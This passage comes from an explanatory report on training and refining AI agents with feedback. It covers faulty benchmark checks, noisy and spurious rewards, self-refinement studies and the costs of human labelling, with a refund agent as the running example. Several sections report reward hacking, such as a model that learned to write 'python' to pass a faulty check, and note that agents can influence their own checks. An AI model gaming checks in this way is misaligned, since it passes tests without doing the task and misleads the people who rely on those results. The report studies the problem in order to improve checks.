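All these methods except *Agentic-DPO* need an environment for the agent to act in. The shop can't use its live systems, because a wrong refund would reach a real customer's bank account. Putta and colleagues likewise note that their search has to undo actions and try others, which real websites don't always allow. The shop would need a copy of its order database with invented orders, working versions of the refund and hand-over tools, simulated customers, a way to return a case to its state after step 3, and a program to check the result. Someone has to update all of this whenever the returns policy or the order system changes, because an outdated environment rewards the agent for following outdated rules.

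When a program can't check the result, the environment needs a judge. On OpenTable, GPT-4V used the final screenshot and the list of actions to judge whether the date, party size and customer details were right, so the success rates in the table probably include some of its mistakes.

Even experienced developers write poor checks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30 per cent of the public tasks are broken in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which coding agents add features to existing software and are graded by tests. Months earlier, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which was also flawed.

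An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1 per cent. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. The faults fell into four groups:

- **Overly strict tests** demand details that the instructions never mention, so they reject working solutions.
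- **Underspecified instructions** leave out a requirement that the tests enforce.
- **Misleading instructions** point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject.
- **Low-coverage tests** check only part of the feature, so they accept incomplete solutions.

The best model passed about 587 of the public tasks, or 80.3 per cent. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have passed weak tests with incomplete work, guessed the missing requirements, or seen the original solutions during pretraining.

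Because SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark rather than training data, the audit doesn't show how much broken tasks harm training. But the benchmark's developers took its tasks from the history of software projects, where the tests were written to verify a single change. Training environments built the same way are likely to have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checks, cites an audit of R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments. In at least a quarter of R2E-Gym's tasks, the auditor found a known-wrong solution that passed the tests.

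### How wrong checks affect training

According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for instance when "0.5" is written as "1/2". Software tests and AI judges more often accept wrong solutions. In one comparison on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a matching program rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An AI judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones.

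If the errors are random, a single number summarises how much of the signal is left:

$$J = 1 - \text{share of wrong attempts accepted} - \text{share of correct attempts rejected}$$

Suppose the shop's check accepts 10 per cent of wrong refunds and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones. A correct attempt receives an average reward of 0.8, and a wrong one 0.1. Training compares attempts with one another, so the agent learns from the difference between these averages, $J$, which is 0.7 here. $J$ is 0.90 for the program above and 0.50 for the AI judge. If $J$ is zero, the agent learns nothing from the check, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to prefer wrong attempts.

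Some models learn well from very noisy rewards. In one study, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for only 30 per cent of questions. In another study, reversing the rewards for 10 per cent of individual attempts lowered scores by 3 to 5 points.

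Systematic errors in feedback can do more damage than random ones. In an experiment with arithmetic problems, a check that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent, because the model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem. A check that rewarded the word only half the time did not have this effect. The risk therefore depends on whether the agent can find a reliable way to pass the check without doing the task, which an error rate measured before training doesn't show.

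Errors that the agent can't exploit usually do less harm. In one study, weak software tests raised the training reward by about 8 points, while performance on separate tests hardly changed. In another, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. The average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10 per cent of the answers, and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

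These results may not carry over to refund agents. Nearly all the studies in the review that trained a model used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents to act over many steps using faulty checks. A refund agent can also change its environment, which gives it more ways to influence a check than a model that only writes an answer.

Checking rejected attempts a second time is often the repair that takes the fewest resources. In one of the reviewed studies, a small model re-examined only the answers that a program had rejected, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6 per cent. This finds correct attempts that the program rejected, but not wrong ones that it accepted. The shop should have staff read samples of both rejected and accepted attempts, taken from the agent's latest work, because new behaviour can expose faults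 that earlier attempts did not.

### When wrong rewards still raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards that carried no information about correctness. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Most of the benefit disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the Qwen model's release.

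Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can change a model's behaviour because of clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Otherwise, random rewards should have no effect on average, because they favour good and bad answers equally often. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while the ceiling for a token with probability 0.9 would be 1.08. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit never restricts the second token's rise. Random updates can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code, which suited the problems.

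Critics suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 per cent of them, whereas Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8 per cent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards improved performance steadily, random ones gave small and unstable gains at best, and reversed ones made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

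Memorisation may not fully explain why random rewards improve some models. Gupta and Joshi cite *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) for evidence that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards, and that clipping is too weak to provide a useful signal by itself. That paper argues that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's responses are, which can help a model that is already strong.

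*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper's explanation is that random rewards can bring out behaviour the starting model can already produce from the information in its prompt.

Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But in all the explanations, the useful behaviour or the answer was already in the model. Random rewards might make the refund agent apply a 90-day rule from its prompt more consistently if it already does so sometimes, but they can't teach it a rule that appears in neither its prompt nor its weights.

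An improvement after training therefore doesn't prove that the checks were accurate. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing the result with a model trained on random rewards, and testing both on problems newer than the model. The shop could repeat a short training run with the passes and failures shuffled among the attempts, then test both agents on cases written since the model's release. Only the difference between the two agents is evidence that the original agent learned anything from the checks.

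## Refining an answer at run time

Training changes how the refund agent handles later cases, but the customer with the cracked kettle needs a correct reply today. In run-time refinement, the agent revises its draft in response to feedback until the agent or a program around it ends the process.

That decision matters because a revision can spoil a good draft as well as repair a bad one. Suppose a share $a$ of the drafts are right, and a round of revision repairs a share $f$ of the wrong drafts and spoils a share $b$ of the right ones. The share that are right afterwards is

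$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

If 80 per cent of drafts are right and revision spoils 5 per cent of those, it loses 4 percentage points of accuracy, so it must repair more than 20 per cent of the wrong drafts to improve accuracy overall. If every round repairs the same fraction $f$ of wrong answers and spoils the same fraction $b$ of right ones, further rounds move the share of right answers towards $f/(f+b)$, wherever it started. Useful feedback raises $f$, lowers $b$ or does both.

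### Where the feedback comes from

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) divides refinement loops into those in which the model evaluates its own output and those that use something external, such as a tool or another model.

| Source | What it might say about the refusal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | "Check that the limit is right" | Misses whatever the agent doesn't know |
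| A tool | The order record shows delivery 35 days ago and a damage report | The agent may draw the wrong conclusion from it |
| Another model | "The customer reported damage, so the 90-day limit applies" | May share the agent's blind spots |
| A person | "I told you it arrived broken" | Slow, and often only a complaint that the reply is wrong |

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, describe self-criticism as circular. If an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the model's criticism of it has the same gap. The same limit applies to a model that trains on its own labels. Tool results avoid this problem, but a model can still misjudge the cause of an error after receiving an accurate error message. Debate between several models doesn't consistently beat simpler single-model methods.

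People often ask models to revise their answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, found that about 10 per cent of 159,134 queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, were requests to refine an earlier answer. Some users specify what to change, while others just ask for something better and leave the model to work out what they disliked.

### Early methods and early doubts

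Two methods from 2023 made run-time refinement popular. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, without further training. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, also stores written feedback from earlier attempts and adds it to the prompt for later ones. Tayal and colleagues report that Reflexion solved 91 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, through self-reflection alone. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists Reflexion among the methods that use outside feedback, so the result is weak evidence for unaided self-criticism.

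Later in 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reported that models often failed to improve consistently on reasoning problems, such as school mathematics, without good outside feedback. Some of the earlier success had depended on information models would not have in practice. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how much this information matters in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*. They ran Self-Refine on two small models, with and without the true answers to show which responses needed revising.

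| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B, average of 10 tests | Qwen3 8B, average of 10 tests | Qwen3 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.9 | 60.9 | 80.2 |
| Self-Refine, unaided | 57.5 | 65.0 | 73.0 |
| Self-Refine with the true answers | 62.3 | 72.8 | 84.4 |

The true answers account for most of the improvement on both models. Unaided revision still helped Qwen3 on common-sense questions and summaries, but it made the model's mathematics worse. Qwen 2.5's small gain came mainly from a competition test where it solved five of 30 problems instead of two.

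Han and colleagues then trained the models to decide whether and when to revise while writing. An answer with revisions earned a reward of 1 if it was clearly better than the model's usual answers without them, −1 if it was clearly worse and −0.5 if it was about the same, which discourages needless changes. This training raised Qwen 2.5's average to 61.7. Qwen3 gained 8.2 points and used 41.6 per cent fewer tokens. Instructing Qwen 2.5 to work this way without the training lowered its average to 40.2. The rewards relied on reference answers, so the method still needed outside feedback, but during training rather than at run time.

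### Knowing what to fix

RefineBench tests how well language models revise their answers to 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Many of the problems come from the California bar exam and essay questions set by South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers corrected them. Experts with doctorates later judged 96 per cent of a sample of 854 items appropriate.

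GPT-4.1 marks each answer, and an answer passes only if it meets every item. This standard is strict, since an answer with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of ten items would pass only 35 per cent of the time. The model being tested gets five turns, the first for its draft and the rest for revisions. In self-refinement it receives no feedback and may stop early. In guided refinement, feedback after each turn identifies the items it failed.

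| Model | First draft | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, told which items it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

None of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points unaided. In law, however, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini gained 5.0. Most models stopped revising around the third or fourth turn, although most of their answers still failed. Models that revised for longer did not tend to score higher.

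DeepSeek-R1's results show both sides of the formula at the start of this section. Lee and colleagues tracked how its answers changed between correct and incorrect, apparently item by item. The first revision corrected about 3 per cent of what was wrong and spoiled 6 per cent of what was right. The second corrected 14 per cent and spoiled 43 per cent. The share of tasks passed hardly changed, so most of the damage must have been to answers that already failed at least one item. The model also used 70 per cent fewer reasoning tokens after its first turn. It had done most of its checking while writing the draft, and in later turns it mainly confirmed that the answer looked consistent.

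To find out whether models could not find faults or could not fix them, the researchers gave two models the complete checklist of what a good answer had to contain, without saying which items the draft had failed. By the fifth turn, Gemini reached 75.8 per cent with the checklist, compared with 31.3 without it, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2 per cent, compared with 4.6. Telling the models which items they had failed added less, another 19 points for Gemini and 21 for Llama. Even then, Gemini failed about 5 per cent of the tasks and Llama about 30 per cent.

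However, a checklist reveals much of how the answer will be graded. An item for the kettle might ask whether the reply refunds £38, which gives away the answer. GPT-4.1 both graded the answers and identified the failed items, so part of the improvement may be better agreement with its interpretation of the checklist. The guided scores are best read as an upper limit on what specific criticism can achieve. An ordinary comment from a customer or colleague would contain far less information.

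In another test, the models received only half of the checklist items as feedback. They handled those items well but still struggled with the rest. If a comment corrects only the refund limit, the agent may therefore not notice that it also addressed the customer by the wrong name.

### Using feedback that is already good

Jiang and colleagues looked for the opposite limit by making the feedback nearly ideal. A solver model attempted questions with known answers and received feedback whenever it was wrong, for up to ten attempts. The researchers compared three levels of feedback:

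- **A verdict** told the solver only that its answer was wrong.
- **Self-generated feedback** came from the solver itself, which could see the correct answer, and the worked solution if there was one, while writing its criticism.
- **Feedback from a stronger model** came from GPT-4.1 mini with the same information.

A filter removed the final answer from the feedback. The loop revised only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall. Doing this in practice requires a way to check which answers are correct.

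Better feedback raised accuracy substantially. When told only whether its answer was correct, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 47 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 86 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With the stronger model's feedback, it reached 73 and 96.5 per cent. But every solver levelled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by using all the correct feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. After ten attempts, even the best models were 15 to 25 per cent below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 per cent below it on GPQA.

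OpenAI's o4-mini classified the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved, with and without extended reasoning, and attributed 63 to 100 per cent of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. Two people checked samples and agreed with 96 per cent of its classifications. The 100 per cent figures come from AIME and GPQA, where few unsolved questions remained. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, which test broader knowledge, 25 to 31 per cent of the failures involved poor feedback.

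The researchers call this feedback resistance, but the term covers both models that keep their old answer and models that try the correction and get it wrong. There is some evidence of each. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those options were wrong, although eliminating rejected options would solve a four-option question by the fourth attempt. On an artificial multiplication task with base-16 rules, no model scored above 20 per cent, which looks more like an inability to carry out the method.

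Making the solver's answers more varied brought little improvement. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any the solver had already tried worked better but did not close the gap. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between getting stuck and the model's confidence, the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, so passing a stuck question to another model might help, though the researchers did not test this.

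A loop can therefore fail because the feedback doesn't identify the fault or because the model can't act on it. Suppose an AI judge identifies the fault in 60 per cent of the shop's wrong drafts, and the agent repairs 90 per cent of those. The loop then repairs 54 per cent of the wrong drafts, and a perfect judge would raise that to 90 per cent. If the agent could repair only half the drafts whose fault it knows, the loop would repair 30 per cent. A perfect judge would raise that to 50 per cent and a perfect agent would raise it to 60, so the shop would do better to improve the agent.

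### Model size and the content of feedback

Results from finance support the same conclusion. In *FinLFQA*, Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that compare two companies' quarterly reports. The models had to cite their evidence and write code for the calculations, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 3 to 15.

| Model | Single pass | Revised on its own feedback | Revised on another model's feedback | Source of the outside feedback |
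|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | Fino1-8B, a finance model |

All three models did worse after revising their answers using their own feedback. With feedback from the 70B model, the 3B model beat its single-pass score but the 1B model did not, which Long and colleagues attribute to the 1B model's lack of capacity. The 8B model improved with feedback from a finance model of its own size, so the source of feedback needn't be larger if it specialises in the subject. But the gains of 0.5 and 0.2 points are small, and the study covers too few models to suggest a minimum size.

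Larger models' results hardly changed when they revised using their own feedback, with GPT-4o going from 13.7 to 13.5. However, the share of code that ran rose from 26 to 30 per cent for GPT-4o and from 20 to 27 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. This was the only part of the task where the models received outside information, because the loop ran their code and returned the result.

*Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* (Wu, Yu and Yin, July 2026) compared different kinds of feedback on two real software bugs, one in displaying file sizes and one in matching file names. A model first revised its own code for ten rounds, until it had settled on a version that ran but failed some hidden tests. The researchers then continued from that version with different feedback. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed over five runs.

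| Feedback | File-size bug | File-name bug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 40% |
| Generic | 14% | 40% |
| Mismatched to the bug | 14% | 40% |
| Report of the error | 47% | 52% |
| Diagnosis of the root cause | Not tested | 100% |

In the kettle example, "please improve this reply" would be generic feedback, and "the tone is too formal" would be mismatched. "The refusal is wrong" would be an error report, and "the customer reported damage, so the 90-day limit applies" would be a diagnosis because it gives the cause. On the file-name bug, results from error reports ranged from a complete repair to a worse program, while the diagnosis led to a full repair in all five runs. Wu and colleagues chose the two bugs partly because feedback made a visible difference, so the table illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

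The strongest models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find more of their own mistakes. In October 2026, *Seq@K* (2026), which proposes a measure of how well models revise after successive pieces of feedback, still cited RefineBench's finding that models improve little when they revise unaided. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote test problems for scientific agents and revised them in response to feedback. The share of hard problems rose over the rounds for both models, and rose more for Claude. This shows that current models still benefit from feedback, but how well they revise without it remains unclear.

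### When another round is worth its cost

Many systems refine an answer for a fixed number of rounds. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) measured three models and found that each round improved quality by less than the last, while tokens and cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. It proves that, under those conditions, the best stopping policy uses the same threshold in every round. In its experiments, this policy consistently beat running a fixed number of rounds.

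A threshold on quality needs a trustworthy measure of quality. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) proposes stopping without a judge, once the text has changed very little for several rounds. Wu and colleagues quote a curve fitted to repeated revisions of abstracts, in which the change above a small floor shrinks each round to about 40 per cent of its previous size. After three more rounds, about 6 per cent of it is left. This rule saves money, but a draft can settle on a wrong answer, as the code in the bug experiment did. Large changes don't prove progress either. In another of their tests, mismatched feedback changed abstracts more than generic feedback did, and neither improved them much.

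The shop can estimate the value of a round from a sample of cases. Suppose it has 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are right, and each wrong decision costs £20. If unaided revision repairs 30 per cent of the wrong drafts and spoils 2 per cent of the right ones, the first round repairs 30 and spoils 18, for a net gain of £240. The remaining errors are harder to repair, so the second round might repair only 5 per cent of them. It would then repair four, spoil another 18 and lose about £280, before computing costs.

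Now suppose a reliable check picks out the 100 wrong drafts and the agent revises only those. The first round corrects 30 drafts and the second corrects three or four, and neither makes a correct answer wrong. The second round is worth about £70, so it is worth running if revising the 70 remaining drafts costs less than £1 each.

For the refund agent, these results suggest the following rules:

- **Check before revising.** Compare the draft with the order record and the returns policy, and leave it alone if it passes. Do this before the agent pays a refund or sends a message, because a later revision can't undo either.
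- **Ask for the cause.** Have the judge name the rule or fact that the draft got wrong. If it can't, give it the missing policy or record instead of asking the agent to try harder.
- **Allow two or three attempts with the same information.** After that, supply a new fact, try another model or pass the case to staff.
- **Keep the best version.** *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) treats the choice of which earlier version to return as a separate problem from when to stop. The last draft may be worse than the second.
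- **Test unaided review before using it.** Where no check exists, compare drafts before and after one round of self-criticism on a gold set, and drop the round if it spoils as many as it repairs.
- **Fix recurring faults at the source.** If the judge keeps correcting the same refund limit, put the rule in the agent's prompt or use the corrected cases for training. Someone should check a stored lesson first, because a wrong one will affect every later case that uses it.

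## What feedback costs in money and time

Most of the improvements described so far take someone's time, whether to give a third rating, write a guideline or repair a faulty check. Their costs differ so widely that a developer with a fixed budget has to choose among them.

### The price of one judgement

Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. A label from an AI judge such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI one. By these figures, a human label cost about 11 times as much as an AI label in 2023 and at least 100 times as much in 2026, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different tasks. Lambert expects the gap to keep growing, because human labour costs about the same from year to year while models of a given quality get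 cheaper.

The cost of an AI judge depends on how much it reads and writes. Suppose a model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. If the judge reads 3,000 tokens, made up of a customer's message, two replies and the returns policy, and writes 500 tokens of reasoning, it costs 1.1 cents. Reading an agent's 64,000-token trajectory would cost about 13 cents. A person paid $60 an hour who needs three hours for the same trajectory would cost $180.

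The developers of Tülu 3 spent $10,000 on scores from GPT-4o, or 3.7 cents for each of 271,000 prompts. At $5 each, one human judgement per prompt would have cost nearly $1.4 million. Even the $10,000 may have been avoidable, since Geng and colleagues got similar results from pairs of small models without any judge.

### A budget for the refund agent

The shop wants 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by three raters. If a judgement takes five minutes and costs $5, the labels cost $150,000 and take 2,500 hours of rater time. The shop also needs a guideline, a pilot, a gold set, some rechecking, and new pairs when the agent changes.

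In a cheaper, mixed plan, an AI judge labels every pair twice, once in each order, at one cent per label. If its verdict changes with the order, or it finds neither reply clearly better, the pair goes to three people. Every quantity in the table is assumed, including the one pair in five that goes to people, and all human work is costed at $60 an hour.

| Item | Assumed quantity | People label every pair | AI judge labels the easy pairs |
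|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 10,000 pairs, of which people label 2,000 in the mixed plan | $150,000 | $30,200 |
| Guideline and pilot | 150 hours | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Gold set | 500 pairs, five raters, ten minutes each | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Setting up the AI judge | 50 hours | None | $3,000 |
| Rechecking | 1,500 judgements | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Two renewals | 2,000 new pairs each time | $60,000 | $12,080 |
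| Total | | $251,500 | $86,780 |
| Human work | | about 4,190 hours | about 1,440 hours |

The mixed plan costs about a third as much. All the savings come from the labels, which fall from 84 per cent of the budget to 49 per cent. The shop can't cut the gold set similarly, because it now needs that set to test the judge as well as the raters.

Labelling the 8,000 easy pairs in the first batch would cost $120,000 with human raters and $160 with the judge. If the judge mislabels 5 per cent more of these pairs than the raters would, the shop gets 400 more wrong labels. Using raters to avoid those errors would cost about $300 per error, which is poor value if the errors are random.

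Errors that all fall on late damage claims would do more harm, but the shop doesn't need to relabel everything to fix them. If the easy pairs include 800 such claims, a random recheck of 500 pairs would turn up about 50, with about 25 of them mislabelled. The shop could then have people label all 800 for $12,000. The main reason to keep the recheck random is to catch errors like these, because a judge with a consistent bias gives its wrong labels with high confidence and so won't send them to people as hard cases.

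The total depends heavily on some of the assumptions. At Lambert's prices of $1 and $10, the first human labels would cost $30,000 and $300,000 respectively. If 40 per cent of pairs were hard for the judge instead of 20 per cent, the mixed plan would cost another $42,000. If raters are right 75 per cent of the time, using the third rater only when the first two disagree would save about $31,000 on the first batch of the human plan.

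The budget leaves out computing and the environment in which an agent practises whole cases. If a programmer needs 400 hours at $100 an hour to build the environment, it costs $40,000, as much as having three raters judge each of 2,700 pairs. Once it is built, each attempt costs only computing, apart from updates.

### What the largest developers pay

Several companies recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to judge and correct AI models' work. One of the largest is Mercor, founded in 2023. The Information, which saw Mercor's financial documents, reported in July 2026 that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Mercor has told potential investors that its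 top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said on 10 November 2026 that the company's gross annualised revenue had reached $3 billion. The Information explains that annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, and Foody put the latest month at $250 million. The $3 billion is a rate of sales, so it doesn't mean that customers paid Mercor that much in 2026.

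Mercor's competitors are also large. Inc. Russia, summarising a TechCrunch report, puts Micro1's gross annualised revenue at $500 million in August 2026 and says Handshake passed $1 billion earlier in the year. According to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue. The companies also sell tests of finished models, so these sums overstate what they earn from feedback alone.

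Much of the money goes to the people who do the work. 茄子's (2026) Chinese summary of The Information's report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, says Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Micro1's net revenue of $150 million to $200 million implies that it passes on a similar share to contractors.

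Dagens PS collected hourly rates, mostly from Mercor's pages. The last column of the table estimates what a customer would pay for five minutes of each contractor's time, assuming the contractor receives two-thirds of the price.

| Work | Hourly pay | Estimated price of a five-minute judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | $1.50–3.10 |
| Average AI trainer across the industry | $31 | $3.90 |
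| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 | $7.50–18.80 |
| Finance experts at Mercor | $60–180 | $7.50–22.50 |
| Average at Mercor | $111 | $13.90 |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 | $13.80–31.30 |

These estimates fit Lambert's range of about $1 to more than $10, and the shop's $5 is slightly above the price for an average trainer. A company that wanted doctors to label 10,000 pairs, with three judgements each, would pay about $410,000 to $940,000.

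Mercor's average pay was $85 an hour in autumn 2025, according to Data Phoenix's *mercor raises 350m at 10b valuation*, so it has since risen by about 30 per cent. The company may have hired more doctors and fewer generalists, rather than paying the same experts more. Workers can also earn far less than the advertised rate. According to Dagens PS, advertisements for Swedish-speaking labellers promised at least €26 an hour, but some workers reported earning closer to €3.

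Developers are also buying environments in which agents can practise. In July 2026, Mercor announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it was acquiring Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. The announcement doesn't give a price per environment, but the two years of work suggest that building them is the main cost.

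Selling ready-made datasets to several customers is another way to spread the cost. Micro1 can do this with some of its datasets, at a gross margin of 80 to 90 per cent. The buyer doesn't have to wait for new labels, but its competitors can buy the same dataset, and none of the responses come from the buyer's own model.

### Do people cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. Their labelling figure is the sum of the estimated revenues of companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. Their computing figure is the sum of the reported costs of the final training runs of leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

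The labelling total covers everything these companies sold, to any buyer and for any model. The computing total covers only the final run of each released model and, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge, leaves out earlier research and the cost of building data centres. If experiments and failed runs brought the total computing cost of these models to more than 3.1 times that of the final runs, then computing cost more than labelling. The labelling total also excludes developers' own staff.

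The largest labelling figure, Scale AI's 2024 revenue of about $870 million, seems sound. Zhu and Kang cite a Bloomberg report for it. It is also consistent with Weinberg's *Scale AI’s Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half*, which reports sales of almost $400 million in half a year, apparently the first half of 2024.

Zhu and Kang's claim that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 can't be true of total spending. If Scale's sales nearly quadrupled to $400 million, they were about $100 million in the first half of 2023. Growth of 88 times from that amount would mean $8.8 billion in 2024, ten times Scale's revenue. Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor, but a July 2026 article in The Information reports that Mercor's gross revenue was just $10 million two years earlier. The 88 may be an average of the companies' growth rates, in which a tiny company that grows a hundredfold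 counts as much as Scale. The 3.1 ratio doesn't depend on the 88-fold figure.

Zhu and Kang also estimate the costs of two models. MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000 at the same price.

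Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more if their price of $100 per example were ten times too high. But that price is their estimate of what a person would charge, and neither calculation shows that people wrote the examples. The two costs would be equal at about $3.60 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. If a model wrote the examples and a program checked them, the true cost could easily be below those amounts.

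Spending on human data has grown quickly since then, as Zhu and Kang predicted. Mercor's annualised revenue in November 2026 was more than three times Scale's revenue for 2024. But according to Inc. Russia's summary of TechCrunch's August report, some researchers think spending on data could match spending on computing in the future, which implies that it hasn't yet. So for the largest developers, the claim is plausible only if "computing" means the final training runs.

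The claim that feedback costs more than computing is more convincing for a small developer who starts from an open model. The refund agent needs $86,780 of feedback even under the mixed plan, while the computing for a small training run can cost as little as the $360 spent on SkyRL-SQL. The shop should therefore try to save on labels first.

### Waiting for the data

A small contract with a data company costs about $500,000, according to Lambert, and might deliver labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer discards more of the early data because the two sides are still working out what the instructions mean. If it discards the first two of six equal batches, labels priced at $5 each end up costing $7.50 per usable label.

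The buyer hopes to see the data improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. An inexperienced team may not be ready to train on each batch as it arrives, and then it can't tell the supplier what to change. The supplier still keeps delivering human comparisons of responses from a model the team no longer trusts. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contributes to a final model.

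Postponing the work is also difficult. Buyers must book specialists in mathematics and programming weeks ahead, because suppliers schedule their workers as tightly as AI laboratories schedule their computers. Suppliers favour large or famous customers, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Security problems can also interrupt supply. 茄子 cites a Wired report that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after an attack in March 2026, and the work had not resumed by late July.

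Foody has said that demand from AI laboratories is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He benefits from that impression, but the rise in his company's revenue fits it. The size of a company's network is a poor guide to how many experts in a given field, such as cardiology, are available at short notice. Dagens PS puts Mercor's network at more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists, while Foody's November statement refers to more than five million experts, so the two figures must count different things.

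Experts also become harder to find as models improve, because they often have to write problems that the model gets wrong. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, told Fast Company that he devises problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT, which answers within half an hour. An expert may have spent days on a problem like that, and it is now too easy to use.

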